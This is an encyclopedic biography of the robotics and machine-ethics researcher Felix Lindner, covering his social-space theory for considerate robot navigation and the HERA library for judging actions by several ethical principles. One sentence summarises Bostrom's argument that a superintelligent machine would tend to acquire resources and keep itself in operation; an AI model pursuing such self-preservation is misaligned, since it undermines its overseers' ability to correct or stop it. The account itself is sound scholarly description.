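# Felix Lindner: from socially aware robots in Hamburg to machine ethics and explainable AI in Ulm

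## Career and posts in Hamburg, Freiburg and Ulm

Felix Lindner was a German computer scientist who wrote formal models that robots working among people can use to determine whether they are standing in someone's way, whether a planned action is morally permissible, and what to answer when asked why they did something. His best-known work is HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library for judging actions by several ethical principles, which he wrote with Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark. Lindner worked at the University of Hamburg from 2009, at the University of Freiburg from 2015 and at Ulm University from 2019, where he was junior professor for explainable artificial intelligence.

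His aim, according to his Ulm University staff page, *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Felix Lindner*, was for robots to make "the right decisions for the right reasons". The reasons are the harder part, because different reasons can produce the same behavior. A household robot might stay out of the bedroom at night because it has a rule about not disturbing sleepers, or because the bedroom carpet confuses its sensors. An owner who has only seen it avoid the bedroom cannot tell which reason applies, but the difference matters when a guest is asleep on the living room sofa. A robot following the rule will stay out of the living room too, while one that was only avoiding the carpet will roll up to the sofa.

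### The fields he worked in

Lindner trained in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that writes facts and rules in a formal language so that a program can draw conclusions from them. For example, a program might be given the fact that a charging station stands in front of a door, the rule that a robot occupies the floor in front of the station while it charges, and the rule that anything on the floor in front of a door blocks the door. The program can then derive that a robot charging there will block the door, although nobody entered that conclusion, and can list the fact and rules it used. A neural network stores what it learns from examples in large arrays of numbers, and nobody can read a list of reasons directly from them. Lindner named his private website Existenzquantor, after the logical symbol for "there is".

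Social robotics deals with robots that share rooms and corridors with people and therefore need to follow social conventions. Even a robot that never hits anyone can seem rude if it drives between two people who are talking or parks in a doorway.

Machine ethics is research on giving machines the ability to judge actions morally. It differs from the ethics of using machines, which covers questions such as whether a hospital should buy care robots at all. An ethicist can discuss that question without knowing how the robots work. A researcher in machine ethics asks how a care robot could work out that it should not lie to a patient to get her to take her medicine.

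Explainable AI is research on systems that can explain their decisions and actions to people. Many researchers start from a trained neural network and try to reconstruct the reasons for its decisions afterwards. Lindner mostly started from models in which the reasons were explicit, though in Ulm he also worked on robots that learn.

### Hamburg, 2009 to 2015

His first paper came out in 2008, before he had a post in Hamburg. It was about robots that use earlier experience to handle objects, and it used sparse distributed memory, a model of human long-term memory that spreads each item over many storage locations so that an incomplete cue can still recover it. A German paper of 2010 dealt with extended landmarks, such as rivers and long streets. A robot told to follow the river as far as the bridge has to connect the word "river" with something in its sensor data, a step that roboticists call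 perceptual anchoring. This is particularly difficult for extended landmarks because they do not fit into a single view.

By then he was a research associate (*wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*, the usual job of a doctoral candidate in Germany) in Hamburg's Knowledge and Language Processing group, where he worked from October 2009 to September 2015. His main co-author there was Carola Eschenbach, a computer scientist who worked on formal accounts of space and the language people use to describe it. He turned with her from landmarks to social spaces, spatial structures that matter for judging whether an agent's behaviour is socially appropriate. He received his doctorate in July 2015 with a thesis on social spaces.

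### Freiburg, 2015 to 2019

In October 2015 Lindner moved to the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence research group in Freiburg. His Ulm University staff page, *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Felix Lindner*, lists this post as "lecturer" in English and as *Akademischer Rat* in German, a civil-service rank for academics who teach and do research below the level of professor. The group was headed by Bernhard Nebel, a specialist in knowledge representation and in planning, the part of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Nebel later worked with Lindner to extend moral judgment from single actions to whole plans.

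Lindner's research changed direction within a year of the move. In 2016 he published a paper on how to count a robot's intrusions into several people's personal space at once, and also a model of a robot's will based on higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. From 2017 on, most of his publications are about moral judgment. In 2016 Bentzen, a philosopher who works with logic, had applied the principle of double effect to dilemmas of social robots. Under this principle, harm may be acceptable as an unintended and proportionate side effect, but never as a means. Both men had papers in the proceedings of that year's Robophilosophy conference, a meeting of philosophers and roboticists, and their first joint papers on HERA followed in 2017.

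The University of Freiburg listed Lindner's courses by term in *Dr. Felix Lindner*. He began in the winter of 2015/16 with the exercise classes for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning, and gave the lecture himself in the summer of 2018. He lectured three times on multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots each make their own decisions and have to cooperate or compete. In the winter of 2016/17 he ran a seminar on autonomous navigation. He taught a lecture course on social robotics in the winter of 2017/18 and a laboratory course on it the following summer.

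CSAuthors, an online computer science bibliography, lists 36 items under Felix Lindner from 2008 to 2023, including the doctoral thesis. One dates from 2008, eight from 2010 to 2015, fifteen from 2016 to 2019 and twelve from 2020 to 2023. Ulm's own list has five more titles from 2021 and 2022, mostly book chapters and workshop papers, which brings the count from 2020 on to seventeen and the total to at least 41.

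Lindner shares his name with a mathematician at the University of Kassel who works on stochastic equations (equations with a random component) and co-wrote a 2024 paper on stochastic wave equations. The *Felix Lindner* page on the citation site Rankless merges the two men into a single scholar of finance and the ethics of AI, so its citation totals are useless for either of them.

### The professorship in Ulm

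The traditional route to a German chair is the *Habilitation*, a second, larger thesis that academics usually write while working under a professor. The alternative is a junior professorship, whose holder becomes a professor early and for a limited time, teaches and supervises doctoral students independently, and is then evaluated. Junior professors are paid at grade W1, the lowest for professors, while full professors with a chair are usually on W3. Ulm University's 2025 advertisement for such a post, *Assistant Professor (W1) of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, offered a term of normally six years and a permanent W3 professorship after a positive evaluation. The university's criteria for promotion in explainable AI, *Fachspezifische Bewertungskriterien der Endevaluation für die Übernahme auf eine W3-Professur*, include at least ten publications in high-ranking international venues.

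Lindner's post at Ulm was one of ten junior professorships in AI that Baden-Württemberg, the south-western German state that includes Freiburg and Ulm, decided to create with six million euros. According to Bingmann (2019), in the press release *Forschung zur „Erklärbaren Künstlichen Intelligenz“* of 9 January, the state would pay 600,000 euros for Ulm's share over four years, and the university would add about 300,000 euros for the fifth and sixth. The other posts went to Freiburg, Heidelberg, Hohenheim, Konstanz, Mannheim and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Bingmann gives the term as six years but, unlike the 2025 advertisement, mentions no promise of promotion at the end.

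Ulm chose explainable AI as the field for a new professorship before it had a candidate. The university's president, Michael Weber, argued that explainable AI was central to making the behaviour of AI systems transparent and to raising people's trust in them and acceptance of them. These are separate goals, since an explanation may lead people to trust a robot that does not deserve it. Lindner's own formula, which requires the right reasons, sets a stricter standard for a robot than acceptance. The post would go to the Institute of Artificial Intelligence or the Institute of Neural Information Processing, depending on the new professor's approach. Lindner, who worked with logic, joined the Institute of Artificial Intelligence.

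He took up the professorship in October 2019, after telling students in Freiburg that he would supervise no new theses or projects there. Its title was the first in his career to contain the word "explainable", but he was interested in the subject earlier. A 2019 conference paper from the end of his Freiburg period was about extracting the reasons behind moral judgments, and from 2017 he had used Immanuel, a talking robot head, for ethical discussions with people.

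### The seminar of 2021 and his writing for other audiences

Lindner kept working with colleagues in Freiburg after he moved to Ulm. In the summer term of 2021 he taught a seminar on the ethics of AI with Nebel and Oliver Müller, a philosopher of technology at Freiburg. *Seminar: Ethics of AI* (Lindner, Nebel and Müller, 2021) divided the subject into eighteen topics under four headings, following the distinction between machine ethics and the ethics of using machines. Applied AI ethics covered autonomous weapons, driverless cars, bias in machine learning and research guidelines. Machine ethics had its own block, in which students read one text on the prospects for a Kantian machine and another on a mobile robot designed on utilitarian principles. Kantian ethics judges an action by duties and respect for persons, while utilitarian ethics judges it by how much good its consequences do. The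 reading for "formal ethics" was Bentzen's 2016 paper on double effect, one of the sources of HERA, so students encountered it as one position among others.

Some of the pairings were clearly meant to provoke debate. On whether robots should have rights, the students got the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's proposal to ground moral consideration in social relations and, for the opposite case, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's essay "Robots Should Be Slaves". Other sessions covered responsibility, fairness, trust as a philosophical concept, and trust in terms of game theory.

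The reading for one topic, "Superintelligence as a danger to humankind", was a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argues that a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, and that machines with quite different goals would still tend to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. The assignment does not show whether Lindner found the argument convincing. Lindner left no known statement on catastrophic risk from AI or press interview.

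His writing for readers outside his specialism was more introductory. He contributed the chapter "Soziale Robotik und KI" (social robotics and AI) to Bendel's German collection *Soziale Roboter* (2021), whose other contributors include Armin Grunwald, who assesses the social consequences of new technologies, and the philosopher Johanna Seibt. In 2022 he wrote a four-page chapter on how to define artificial intelligence for a book on digital phenotyping, in which psychologists and doctors study people's behaviour using data from their phones and other sensors.

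### After Lindner

Lindner died on 23 April 2023. His colleagues at the institute published a short notice on his staff page, writing that they would miss him very much. It is the only obituary found so far. His last listed paper, on combining pictures and text to explain a robot's choice of route, appeared the same year.

Almost two years later, Ulm looked for a new junior professor in the same field at the same institute. Glimm (2025) announced the vacancy in *Assistant/Junior Professorship Position XAI at Ulm University*, posted on 24 February to a mailing list for description logic, a family of formal languages for knowledge representation. The field had changed since 2019, and the topics Ulm now wanted included the interpretability of generative AI models and neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit knowledge. Ulm also hoped for a connection with its research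 training group on explainable AI in medicine. The list of topics included neither robots nor machine ethics.

Gesina Schwalbe has since taken over the post. Ulm University's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), lists her among the year's new appointments, coming from Lübeck, and her website gives April 2026 as the start of her professorship. She wrote her doctoral thesis on the safety of the neural networks that cars use to perceive their surroundings, and she now looks for ways to extract concepts from such networks in a form that people can check and correct. Lindner, by contrast, usually wrote the concepts down first and then had the robot reason with them.

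## Social spaces and considerate robots

A robot can cross a busy station without touching anyone and still block the ticket machine when it stops to recalculate its route. Collision avoidance does not prevent this, because the robot is not about to hit anything. Lindner spent most of his time in Hamburg working on what information a robot needs to choose a better place to stop.

In a talk in Lausanne, *Considered Robot Behaviour in Social Space* (2012), Lindner aimed for agents that reason about how their behaviour affects others and consider what those others need. This is more demanding than the usual standard in AI, where researchers use the word "social" loosely enough to include ants that follow each other's scent trails and programs that obey rules set for them. He gave the talk for "Making Space – The Ontology of Social Interaction", a project that joined Hamburg with Aarhus University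 and the University of Southern Denmark. An ontology here is an account of what kinds of things exist in a domain and how they relate to each other.

### Why distance rules fall short

Many roboticists took their idea of polite distance from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who described in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) how far apart people stand in different kinds of encounter. Hall's intimate zone extends 45 centimetres from the body, the personal zone 120 centimetres and the social zone 360 centimetres, with the public zone beyond. A programmer can easily apply these figures by drawing rings around every person on the robot's map and penalizing routes that cross the inner rings.

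Distance rules can allow a robot to get in people's way. A robot half a metre in front of a ticket machine and four metres from the nearest traveller is in her public zone, where Hall would expect a stranger to be, but it still blocks her from buying a ticket. If two people are talking across a hall, three metres apart, a robot that drives exactly midway between them stays 1.5 metres from each, outside both personal zones, but interrupts their conversation. Distance rules can also forbid too much, since a robot that hands someone a cup has to come within arm's length.

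Researchers had a better tool for conversations, the F-formation described by Adam Kendon. People who talk together leave a shared space in the middle, stand in a band around it and keep a strip behind them as a buffer. This accounts for the two people in the hall but not for the ticket machine. When Lindner reviewed the robotics literature, he found no agreement on which concept suited which problem. Some researchers had reinvented existing concepts under new names, and others used the same name for different things.

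### Spaces, zones and meanings

Lindner and Eschenbach responded in 2011 with a general theory of social spaces. They wanted a fixed vocabulary and a compact set of axioms that would cover both Hall's rings and Kendon's formations, so that researchers could compare their models and robots could reason with them.

Lindner and Eschenbach's theory starts from the sociologist Martina Löw's idea that arrangements of things at places produce social space. In their theory, a person produces a personal space, a conversation produces an activity space, and somebody's claim to a desk produces a territory.

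A social space consists of social zones, which determine the area it covers on the floor. The relations between zones are topologically stable, meaning that zones may change size but still contain and touch the same zones. For example, people tolerate much smaller distances in a crowded lift than in a park, but the intimate zone still lies inside the personal zone.

Zones also carry what Lindner called a normative meaning, which is the difference that being there makes to whether an agent is behaving well. He set two conditions on it. The meaning does not change within a zone, and no two zones of the same social space have the same meaning. With *m* for the normative meaning of a region, one can write them in first-order logic as:

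- ∀z ∀r (Zone(z) ∧ Part(r, z) → m(r) = m(z))
- ∀s ∀x ∀y (ZoneOf(x, s) ∧ ZoneOf(y, s) ∧ x ≠ y → m(x) ≠ m(y))

Without these conditions, a zone could have two meanings, and there would be no single answer to whether a robot may enter it. Two zones could also share a meaning, in which case the boundary between them would not affect what the robot should do. When both conditions hold, a robot can ignore its exact coordinates and reason about the handful of zones it is in, which suits a logic program much better than a continuous map does.

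In this account, personal space consists of concentric ellipses centred on the person. Each zone represents a degree of intimacy as the person perceives it, and each boundary marks a qualitative change in that degree. The general definition does not specify distances. Lindner stressed that Hall's four zones describe a North American variety of personal space, so a robot could use the same axioms with other measurements elsewhere.

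| Social space | Producer | Zones | What an intrusion affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal space | A person | Concentric ellipses | Perceived intimacy |
| Activity space | An activity | Places for the participants, and the space the activity itself needs | Whether the activity can continue |
| Territory | A claim | A centre and a margin | The claimant's rights, possessions and integrity |
| Affordance space | A possibility for action | Areas for agents with different needs and abilities | Whether others can still act |

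Territory is the only type of social space that a robot can violate when nobody is there. Kim Reichert studied this case in a bachelor thesis, *Robotic Infringement of Human Territories in Office Environments* (2013), which Lindner supervised with Christopher Habel. Twenty people aged 23 to 64 listened to a recorded story in which a robot entered their imagined office six times, each time to do something different. In the story, they were present for three of the visits and absent for the other three. Reichert measured their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, and gave them questionnaires. How intrusive the robot seemed depended significantly on what it was doing, and the effect of the owner's presence varied with the robot's activity. Responses also differed between older and younger participants, but not between men and women. Because the study had twenty participants and no actual robot,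 it is better evidence that people have a concept of robotic trespass than of how they would react to a real robot entering their office.

The 2011 theory also covered permissions. Lindner and Eschenbach expressed them in the situation calculus, a logic that describes how actions change the world, so a permission can depend on what has happened before. For example, a robot without permission to enter an office can ask at the door, receive permission and then go in.

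### The blocked doorway

In the Lausanne talk, Lindner conceded that personal space, activity space and territory do "not yet explain why a robot should not block a doorway". An empty doorway contains no person or activity, and often nobody in particular has a claim to it. But a robot standing there takes away the possibility of walking through.

The psychologist James J. Gibson had introduced the word "affordance" for such possibilities, which an environment offers a particular agent. Stairs afford climbing to many people but are an obstacle for most robots. Lindner analysed an affordance as a fit between the agent's abilities and the object's dispositions, meaning its relevant physical properties. In his example, a person 1.80 metres tall and 50 centimetres wide stands in front of a doorway two metres high and 65 centimetres wide. The doorway affords passage to this person because the measurements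 fit, but it would not to a robot 70 centimetres wide. The affordance exists even when no one is walking through, and many people can use it one after another.

An affordance space is the space an agent needs to use an affordance. For a light switch, it is the area from which somebody can reach the switch. Because arms differ in length, this area is different for a tall adult than for a child or a small robot, and the theory represents such differences as different zones. Lindner thought that he and Eschenbach were the first to describe affordance spaces.

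With this concept he could define blocking. An agent causes a conflict if it is in a zone of an affordance space without intending to use the affordance. For an agent *a* and an affordance *f*:

- InZone(a, f) ∧ ¬IntendsToUse(a, f) → Conflict(a, f)

A traveller buying a ticket and a robot recalculating its route may stand in the same spot in front of a ticket machine, but only the robot is blocking it. Measuring distance cannot distinguish the two cases because they differ in intention. Intentions are hard to see, so Lindner proposed inferring them from position. For example, someone who stands where people stand to use a switch might intend to use it. This is abduction, reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation, and it can go wrong. People could also make this inference about the robot and start queuing behind it.

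Lindner also defined an affordance as vulnerable if using some other affordance would block it. A robot can therefore notice, before it starts an activity, that the activity will get in somebody's way.

### Choosing a place to stand

From 2013 Lindner and Eschenbach applied these concepts to what they called activity placement, the problem of choosing where a robot should carry out an activity. The robot should consider both its own possibilities for action and other people's. In their solution, affordance spaces provide the places from which the robot can carry out the activity, and socio-spatial reasons count for or against using each place. The idea of a reason comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and here it means a fact that counts for or against an action, such as the fact that the robot would block a door.

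The Lausanne talk uses a simple example with a light switch, a door and a robot that is to turn on the light. Suppose the switch is on the wall beside the door. The robot first works out where it can reach the switch from, given its own arm, and gets an area that stretches from the front of the door to a free piece of wall. It can switch on the light from spot A, in front of the door, or spot B, by the wall, so the reason in favour is the same for each. But A is also in the affordance space of the door, which the robot does not intend to open, and this is a reason against A. There is no reason against B, so the robot goes there.

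The choice becomes harder if someone is standing close to B. The robot would then block the door at A or intrude on that person's space at B. Lindner and Eschenbach drew on research by Jean-François Bonnefon, Didier Dubois and colleagues into how to weigh pros and cons whose importance nobody can express in exact numbers. One method compares the most important reasons first and considers lesser ones only if those leave a tie. If the door is an emergency exit, keeping it clear matters more and the robot squeezes in at B. If it belongs to a rarely used cupboard, A is better. The logic can make this comparison reliably, but someone has to tell the robot how important cupboards and emergency exits are.

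Marking keep-clear areas on the robot's map, like the lines painted in front of a fire station, could avoid much of this apparatus. Lindner and Eschenbach considered this option in a 2017 chapter. They thought it works for safety zones in a known building, but that more general mechanisms might be necessary where nobody has mapped everything in advance and some useful objects move. They mentioned a prototype robotic cash machine, where the place customers need to stand moves with the machine, so a line on a map would soon be in the wrong place.

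The subtitle of Lindner's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Soziale Roboter und soziale Räume*, describes an affordance-based conception of considerate action (*rücksichtsvolles Handeln*). In 2011 affordance space had been one of five types of space, along with penetrated space, which Lindner left out of his list in Lausanne. By 2015 affordances had become the basis of the whole approach. This makes sense, because the older concepts could not handle the ticket machine and the doorway.

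### Apologies and headcounts

Lindner brought personal space into the placement problem in *A conceptual model of personal space for human-aware robot activity placement* (2015). In the same year, he and Timo Baumann, a specialist in speech processing at Hamburg, asked what a robot should say when every route leads through somebody's personal space and it has to come too close.

*Towards a Social Robot that Incrementally Justifies Personal-Space Intrusion* gives the example of a hospital robot on its way to rescue a patient in another corridor. Its planned path crosses the personal space of a person standing in the hallway. Her presence is a reason against driving on, and the patient's need is a reason for it. The robot decides to continue and uses both reasons in what it says, the first as an apology and the second as a justification. As soon as its path overlaps her space, it says "Excuse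 me, I need to pass urgently", then mentions the patient and thanks her. If she steps aside early, it leaves out the patient and thanks her at once. This requires incremental speech production, in which the program can still change a sentence while speaking it.

Baumann and Lindner made simulation videos of three versions of a robot: one that always said the full sentence, one that shortened it when the person moved, and one that passed in silence. Observers rated the robot that gave its reason as significantly more polite than the silent one. They rated the robot that finished its sentence after the person had moved as significantly less natural. The results fit the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the situation needs and no more.

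Baumann and Lindner had proposed that a robot which gives its reasons may create a joint commitment, so that the person helps it to get past. The experiment did not test this, because participants rated the robot's manners from a video and had no chance to step aside. Later results on incremental speech were also mixed. Jensen, Langedijk and Fischer (2020) contrast the Hamburg result with two other simulation studies, one in which robots with incremental speech seemed less natural and one in which they seemed less likable. The technical problem also remained after the project ended. *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (2025) describes the language models of its time as not fully incremental, because they could not revise an interpretation or an output in light of newer observations.

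In *How to Count Multiple Personal-Space Intrusions in Social Robot Navigation* (2016), Lindner asked whether a robot ought to intrude on one person to avoid intruding on several. Path planners usually settle this implicitly, through the formula that combines the penalties for each intrusion. Suppose one route comes very close to a single person, for a penalty of 4, and another brushes past three people, for a penalty of 2 each. A planner that adds up the penalties compares 4 with 6 and takes the first route. A planner that looks only at the worst single intrusion compares 4 with 2 and takes the second. A programmer who picks either formula takes a position on whether the number of people affected should count, a question that philosophers usually discuss with lives at stake. Lindner proposed four ways of combining the penalties, discussed the philosophical arguments and ran a pilot study.

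The question applied to his own earlier work. For the Lausanne talk, he had written a planner that minimised the number of violations by a museum guide robot as it moved through the building. The planner was based on the assumption that fewer violations are better, no matter who suffers them.

### Working programs and learned navigation

The museum guide was a small demonstration. Lindner wrote it in GOLOG, a programming language based on the situation calculus, and called the planner simplistic. The planner treated social zones as places with restrictions on entry, and the robot could also acquire permissions or give signals. For the work on activity placement, he and Eschenbach had access to a PR2, a two-armed research robot, in a Hamburg laboratory. The apologising robot ran as software in a simulation. None of this work put a robot in a real station or hospital for weeks, which would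 have been the proper test of the theory.

Several theoretical problems also remained open in 2012. Lindner was still asking whether a social zone is a place, an entity located in space, or a role that a region plays for a while. He did not yet know how to represent normative meanings so that a robot could reason about them efficiently, or how it should keep track of a social space that changes. He also noticed that an action can be rude because of its timing even when the location is fine, as when somebody talks to a lecturer right before the lecture.

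Hall's distances are still in use. The social navigation metrics in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025) include the clearance a robot keeps from what it encounters and the rate or duration of its intrusions into personal space. A robot would score very well on both even if it blocked a ticket machine, provided it stayed far enough from people. Some path planners account for more than personal space. Vega, Cintas and colleagues, in *Socially-accepted Path-planning for Autonomous Robot Navigation based on Social Interaction Spaces*, also keep the robot out of areas where people interact with each other or with objects, much as Lindner's activity spaces would.

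Other researchers have robots learn the conventions instead of writing them down by hand. *Learning social navigation from demonstrations with conditional neural processes* calls it unrealistic to hand-craft techniques for each domain, since good behaviour varies with the environment, the society and crowd density. The system learns from observations how to plan a route and how to steer. When it detects a situation unlike those in its training, it switches to simpler reactive programs, which keep the robot safe. In tests it intruded on personal zones less often.

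The objection is serious, but it applies to only part of Lindner's work. His axioms are general and need no rewriting for a new building. The laborious part is entering the knowledge they rely on: that ticket machines exist, what people do with them, where they stand to do it and how much it matters. A learning system may pick this up from examples. However, one entry about ticket machines works for every station, including those where nobody has recorded demonstrations. In an unfamiliar place, the learning system falls back on programs that prevent collisions but still allow the robot to stop in a doorway.

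With Lindner's approach, the robot also keeps the facts behind its decision to go to B, or to pass the person in the hallway, and can use them in an apology. None of these metrics measure that advantage. A learned controller may drive just as well, but it has no such list of facts.

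## HERA: judging actions by several ethical principles

Lindner's 2016 paper on personal space offered four ways to weigh one large intrusion against several small ones. HERA, whose first papers appeared in 2017, takes a similar approach to more serious questions. A programmer describes a situation once, and the software evaluates it under each of several ethical theories.

HERA's formal starting point was Bentzen's 2016 paper on double effect and social robots, which represented dilemmas as networks of causes and effects and expressed the principle of double effect as conditions on such a network. Lindner contributed his work on logic for considerate robots and a robot to try the theory on. Nebel co-wrote the main paper on HERA, and the tools for judging whole sequences of actions later came from his field, planning.

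### Why one theory was not enough

Most earlier systems either labelled particular actions as forbidden or looked for the option with the highest utility. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) gives three reasons for building several ethical theories into a robot. A plan that satisfies several principles may be acceptable to more people. If the principles conflict, the robot can hesitate, signal its uncertainty and ask a human. Designers can also give robots different personalities by varying their moral views.

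The argument from disagreement is the most convincing, because a robot with a single theory cannot detect that a case is controversial. The robot cannot always ask, though, and waiting for an answer also has consequences. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension. The argument from agreement is weaker than it looks, because the first principles implemented in HERA all take their values from the same description of the situation, and one wrong number can lead all of them to the wrong verdict.

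### Causal agency models

HERA's description of a situation is a causal agency model, a tuple (A, C, F, I, u, W):

- A contains the possible actions, including refraining.
- C contains the consequences, each of which is either true or false.
- F contains an equation for each consequence, which determines when it occurs.
- I lists what the agent intends with each action.
- u assigns a whole number, the utility, to actions and consequences. The absence of a consequence can have a utility too.
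- W contains the available options, each with exactly one action.

The format is a variant of computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern's causal networks. It allows no causal loops, so the program can calculate all the consequences of an action. The agent always intends the action itself, and can intend a consequence only if the action influences it.

Some principles also depend on what caused what. For this HERA uses the but-for test familiar from law: *y* caused *φ* if both happened and *φ* would not have happened but for *y*. For a model M and a chosen option w:

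- y ⇝ φ if and only if M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ and M₍¬y₎, w ⊨ ¬φ

M₍¬y₎ is the same model with *y* forced to be false, regardless of its equation. The program recalculates the consequences and checks whether *φ* still holds.

### The care robot's lie

A care robot is supposed to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise and eat well, but he is unmotivated. The robot tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. This is untrue, but Mr Smith starts exercising. The model has four equations:

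- false belief := lie
- motivated := false belief
- exercises := motivated
- healthy := exercises

The false belief has a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. The robot intends to tell the lie and to make Mr Smith healthy.

The utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. Lying gives −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining gives −5, so the robot should lie. The Pareto principle forbids an option only if another dominates it, meaning the other is better in some respect and worse in none. Mr Smith loses a true belief if the robot lies and his health if it refrains, so neither option dominates the other and both are permissible.

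The principle of double effect has five conditions:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. The agent intends something good.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
5. The good among the action's direct consequences outweighs the bad.

The lie meets four of the conditions of double effect. The act of lying has no negative utility in this model, the robot intends health and does not intend the false belief, and the balance is positive. To check the condition on means, the program leaves the lie in place but sets the false belief to false, as if Mr Smith had not believed the robot. He is then not motivated, does not exercise and does not become healthy. The false belief is therefore a but-for cause of his health, so the lie fails this condition and double effect forbids it.

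The modeller could also attach the −1 to the lie itself, as someone who thinks lying is inherently wrong would. The principle of double effect still forbids the lie, but now because the action is bad, so a robot asked for its reasons would have to give a different answer.

Lindner and colleagues compared this case with a sinking boat and with the runaway trolley, which will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one.

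| Option | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Leave the trolley alone | Forbidden | Permitted | Not applicable |
| Throw a man off the boat | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Throw nobody off | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Lie to Mr Smith | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do not lie | Forbidden | Permitted | Not applicable |

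The paper is not quite consistent about how the principle of double effect applies to refraining. Its table marks the principle as not applicable, because refraining has no direct consequences in these models, but its text describes refraining as permissible in the trolley and lying cases.

### The man thrown overboard

Four people are in a boat that is about to sink under their weight. If the crew throws the biggest of them into the sea, he dies and the other three live. If not, all four drown. The equations are:

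- sinks := ¬throw
- big man dies := throw ∨ sinks
- others die := sinks

HERA permits the throw under the principle of double effect, though one might expect the principle to forbid it. Lindner and colleagues explain that the throw is not a but-for cause of the man's death, because without it the boat would sink and he would drown anyway.

This exposes a weakness in the but-for test, which fails whenever a second cause is ready to produce the same effect. Someone who throws a man into the sea to drown has killed him, even if he would have died a little later anyway. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) acknowledge the problem in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, using the example of an agent who shoots a man already dying of poison. By the but-for test, the shot did not cause his death. Halpern has more elaborate definitions of causation, but Lindner and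 Bentzen kept the simple one because it was enough for their examples.

However, the verdict on the boat would be the same under a better test. In the model, the others live because the man's weight is gone, and they would live even if he survived in the water, so his death is a side effect. Counting it against throwing him overboard lowers the balance from 3 to 2, which is still positive.

The weakness matters more for HERA's do-no-harm principle, which forbids causing any harm. If the principle relies on the but-for test, it does not forbid throwing the man overboard or shooting the man who has taken poison.

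### People as means and as ends

The first models represented deaths and false beliefs but not the people affected by them. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, because a principle may need to distinguish a person who only suffers from an action from one who also benefits. For example, the robot deceives Mr Smith for the sake of his own health, so he both suffers and benefits from the action.

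Lindner and Bentzen added the people in 2018 in order to formalize Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. The new models list everyone whose treatment matters morally, including the agent, and record whether each action or consequence affects them positively or negatively. They also list the goals of each action. The definitions are:

- An action treats person *p* as an end if at least one of its goals affects *p* positively and none affects *p* negatively.
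- It treats *p* as a means if the action, or something it causes, affects *p* and helps to bring about a goal.
- It is permissible if ∀p (Means(p) → End(p)).

In Lindner and Bentzen's example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. Everyone benefits, so utilitarianism and double effect permit the gift. The Kantian principle forbids it, because Bob uses Alice's happiness without having it as a goal. It would permit the gift if he also wanted Alice to be happy. This requirement is very demanding, because taxi passengers would need to have their driver's earnings among their goals.

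In other cases the Kantian principle is more lenient than double effect. It allows a man to have his leg amputated to save his life, although the amputation is a harmful means, because he benefits from the goal. It also permits the care robot's lie to Mr Smith. His false belief is a harmful means, but the goal is his health, so the robot also treats him as an end. Kant rejected even well-meant lies, so he would hardly have accepted this. Lindner and Bentzen did not claim to interpret him correctly, but their definition does forbid one of his own examples, borrowing money with no intention of repaying it, because the borrower's goal of keeping the money harms the lender.

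Lindner and Bentzen also offered a stricter reading, in which an action treats everyone affected by its direct consequences as a means. Under this reading, the person on the trolley's side track is treated as a means, even though his death saves nobody. They left the choice between the readings to the modeller. For people in need, they added a rule to choose a permissible action whose goals benefit the most people, so Bob has to rescue the drowning Alice. They found no satisfactory way to handle Kant's example of a man who wastes his talents, since both laziness and hard work benefit him.

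Another difficulty for duty-based ethics is that one action can have several descriptions. The robot's remark about the junkyard is both a lie and an attempt to help Mr Smith, and a rule may forbid the lie but recommend the help. Lindner addressed this kind of reasoning in a single-authored paper, *Permissibility-Under-A-Description Reasoning for Deontological Robots* (2020).

### Judging whole plans

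A household robot carries out sequences of actions, and judging each step separately can give the wrong result. For example, a utilitarian robot that judged steps this way could never accept a small loss now for a large gain later. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore extends the principles to plans. Its formalism also includes events that the robot does not cause, such as the trolley moving forward. Ulm University lists a journal version from 2020.

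Redundant causes required a change to the test for means. Suppose a robot switches on the light and also lights a candle so that somebody can see an object. The object stays visible if either light is removed, so a test that removes one at a time would not count lighting the room as a means to seeing the object. Removing all effects of the same kind does not always work either. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses has no effect on the final state of the light, although removing one does. The program therefore has to try removing every combination of effects.

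This only partly fixes the but-for test. A plan in which the robot both poisons and shoots a man now violates do-no-harm, because he lives if the program removes both actions. But if somebody else poisoned him, the robot's shot still doesn't violate it, because he would die anyway.

Trying every combination of actions takes time because a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets. Lindner and colleagues proved how hard it is to check a plan under each principle.

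| Principle | What the program has to check | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Whether any single action is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Whether leaving out some actions would avoid a harm | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | Whether a goal depends on harmful effects | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The same, plus four easier conditions | co-NP-complete |
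| Utilitarianism | Whether any plan could reach a better final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | Whether any other plan would avoid a harm | PSPACE-complete |

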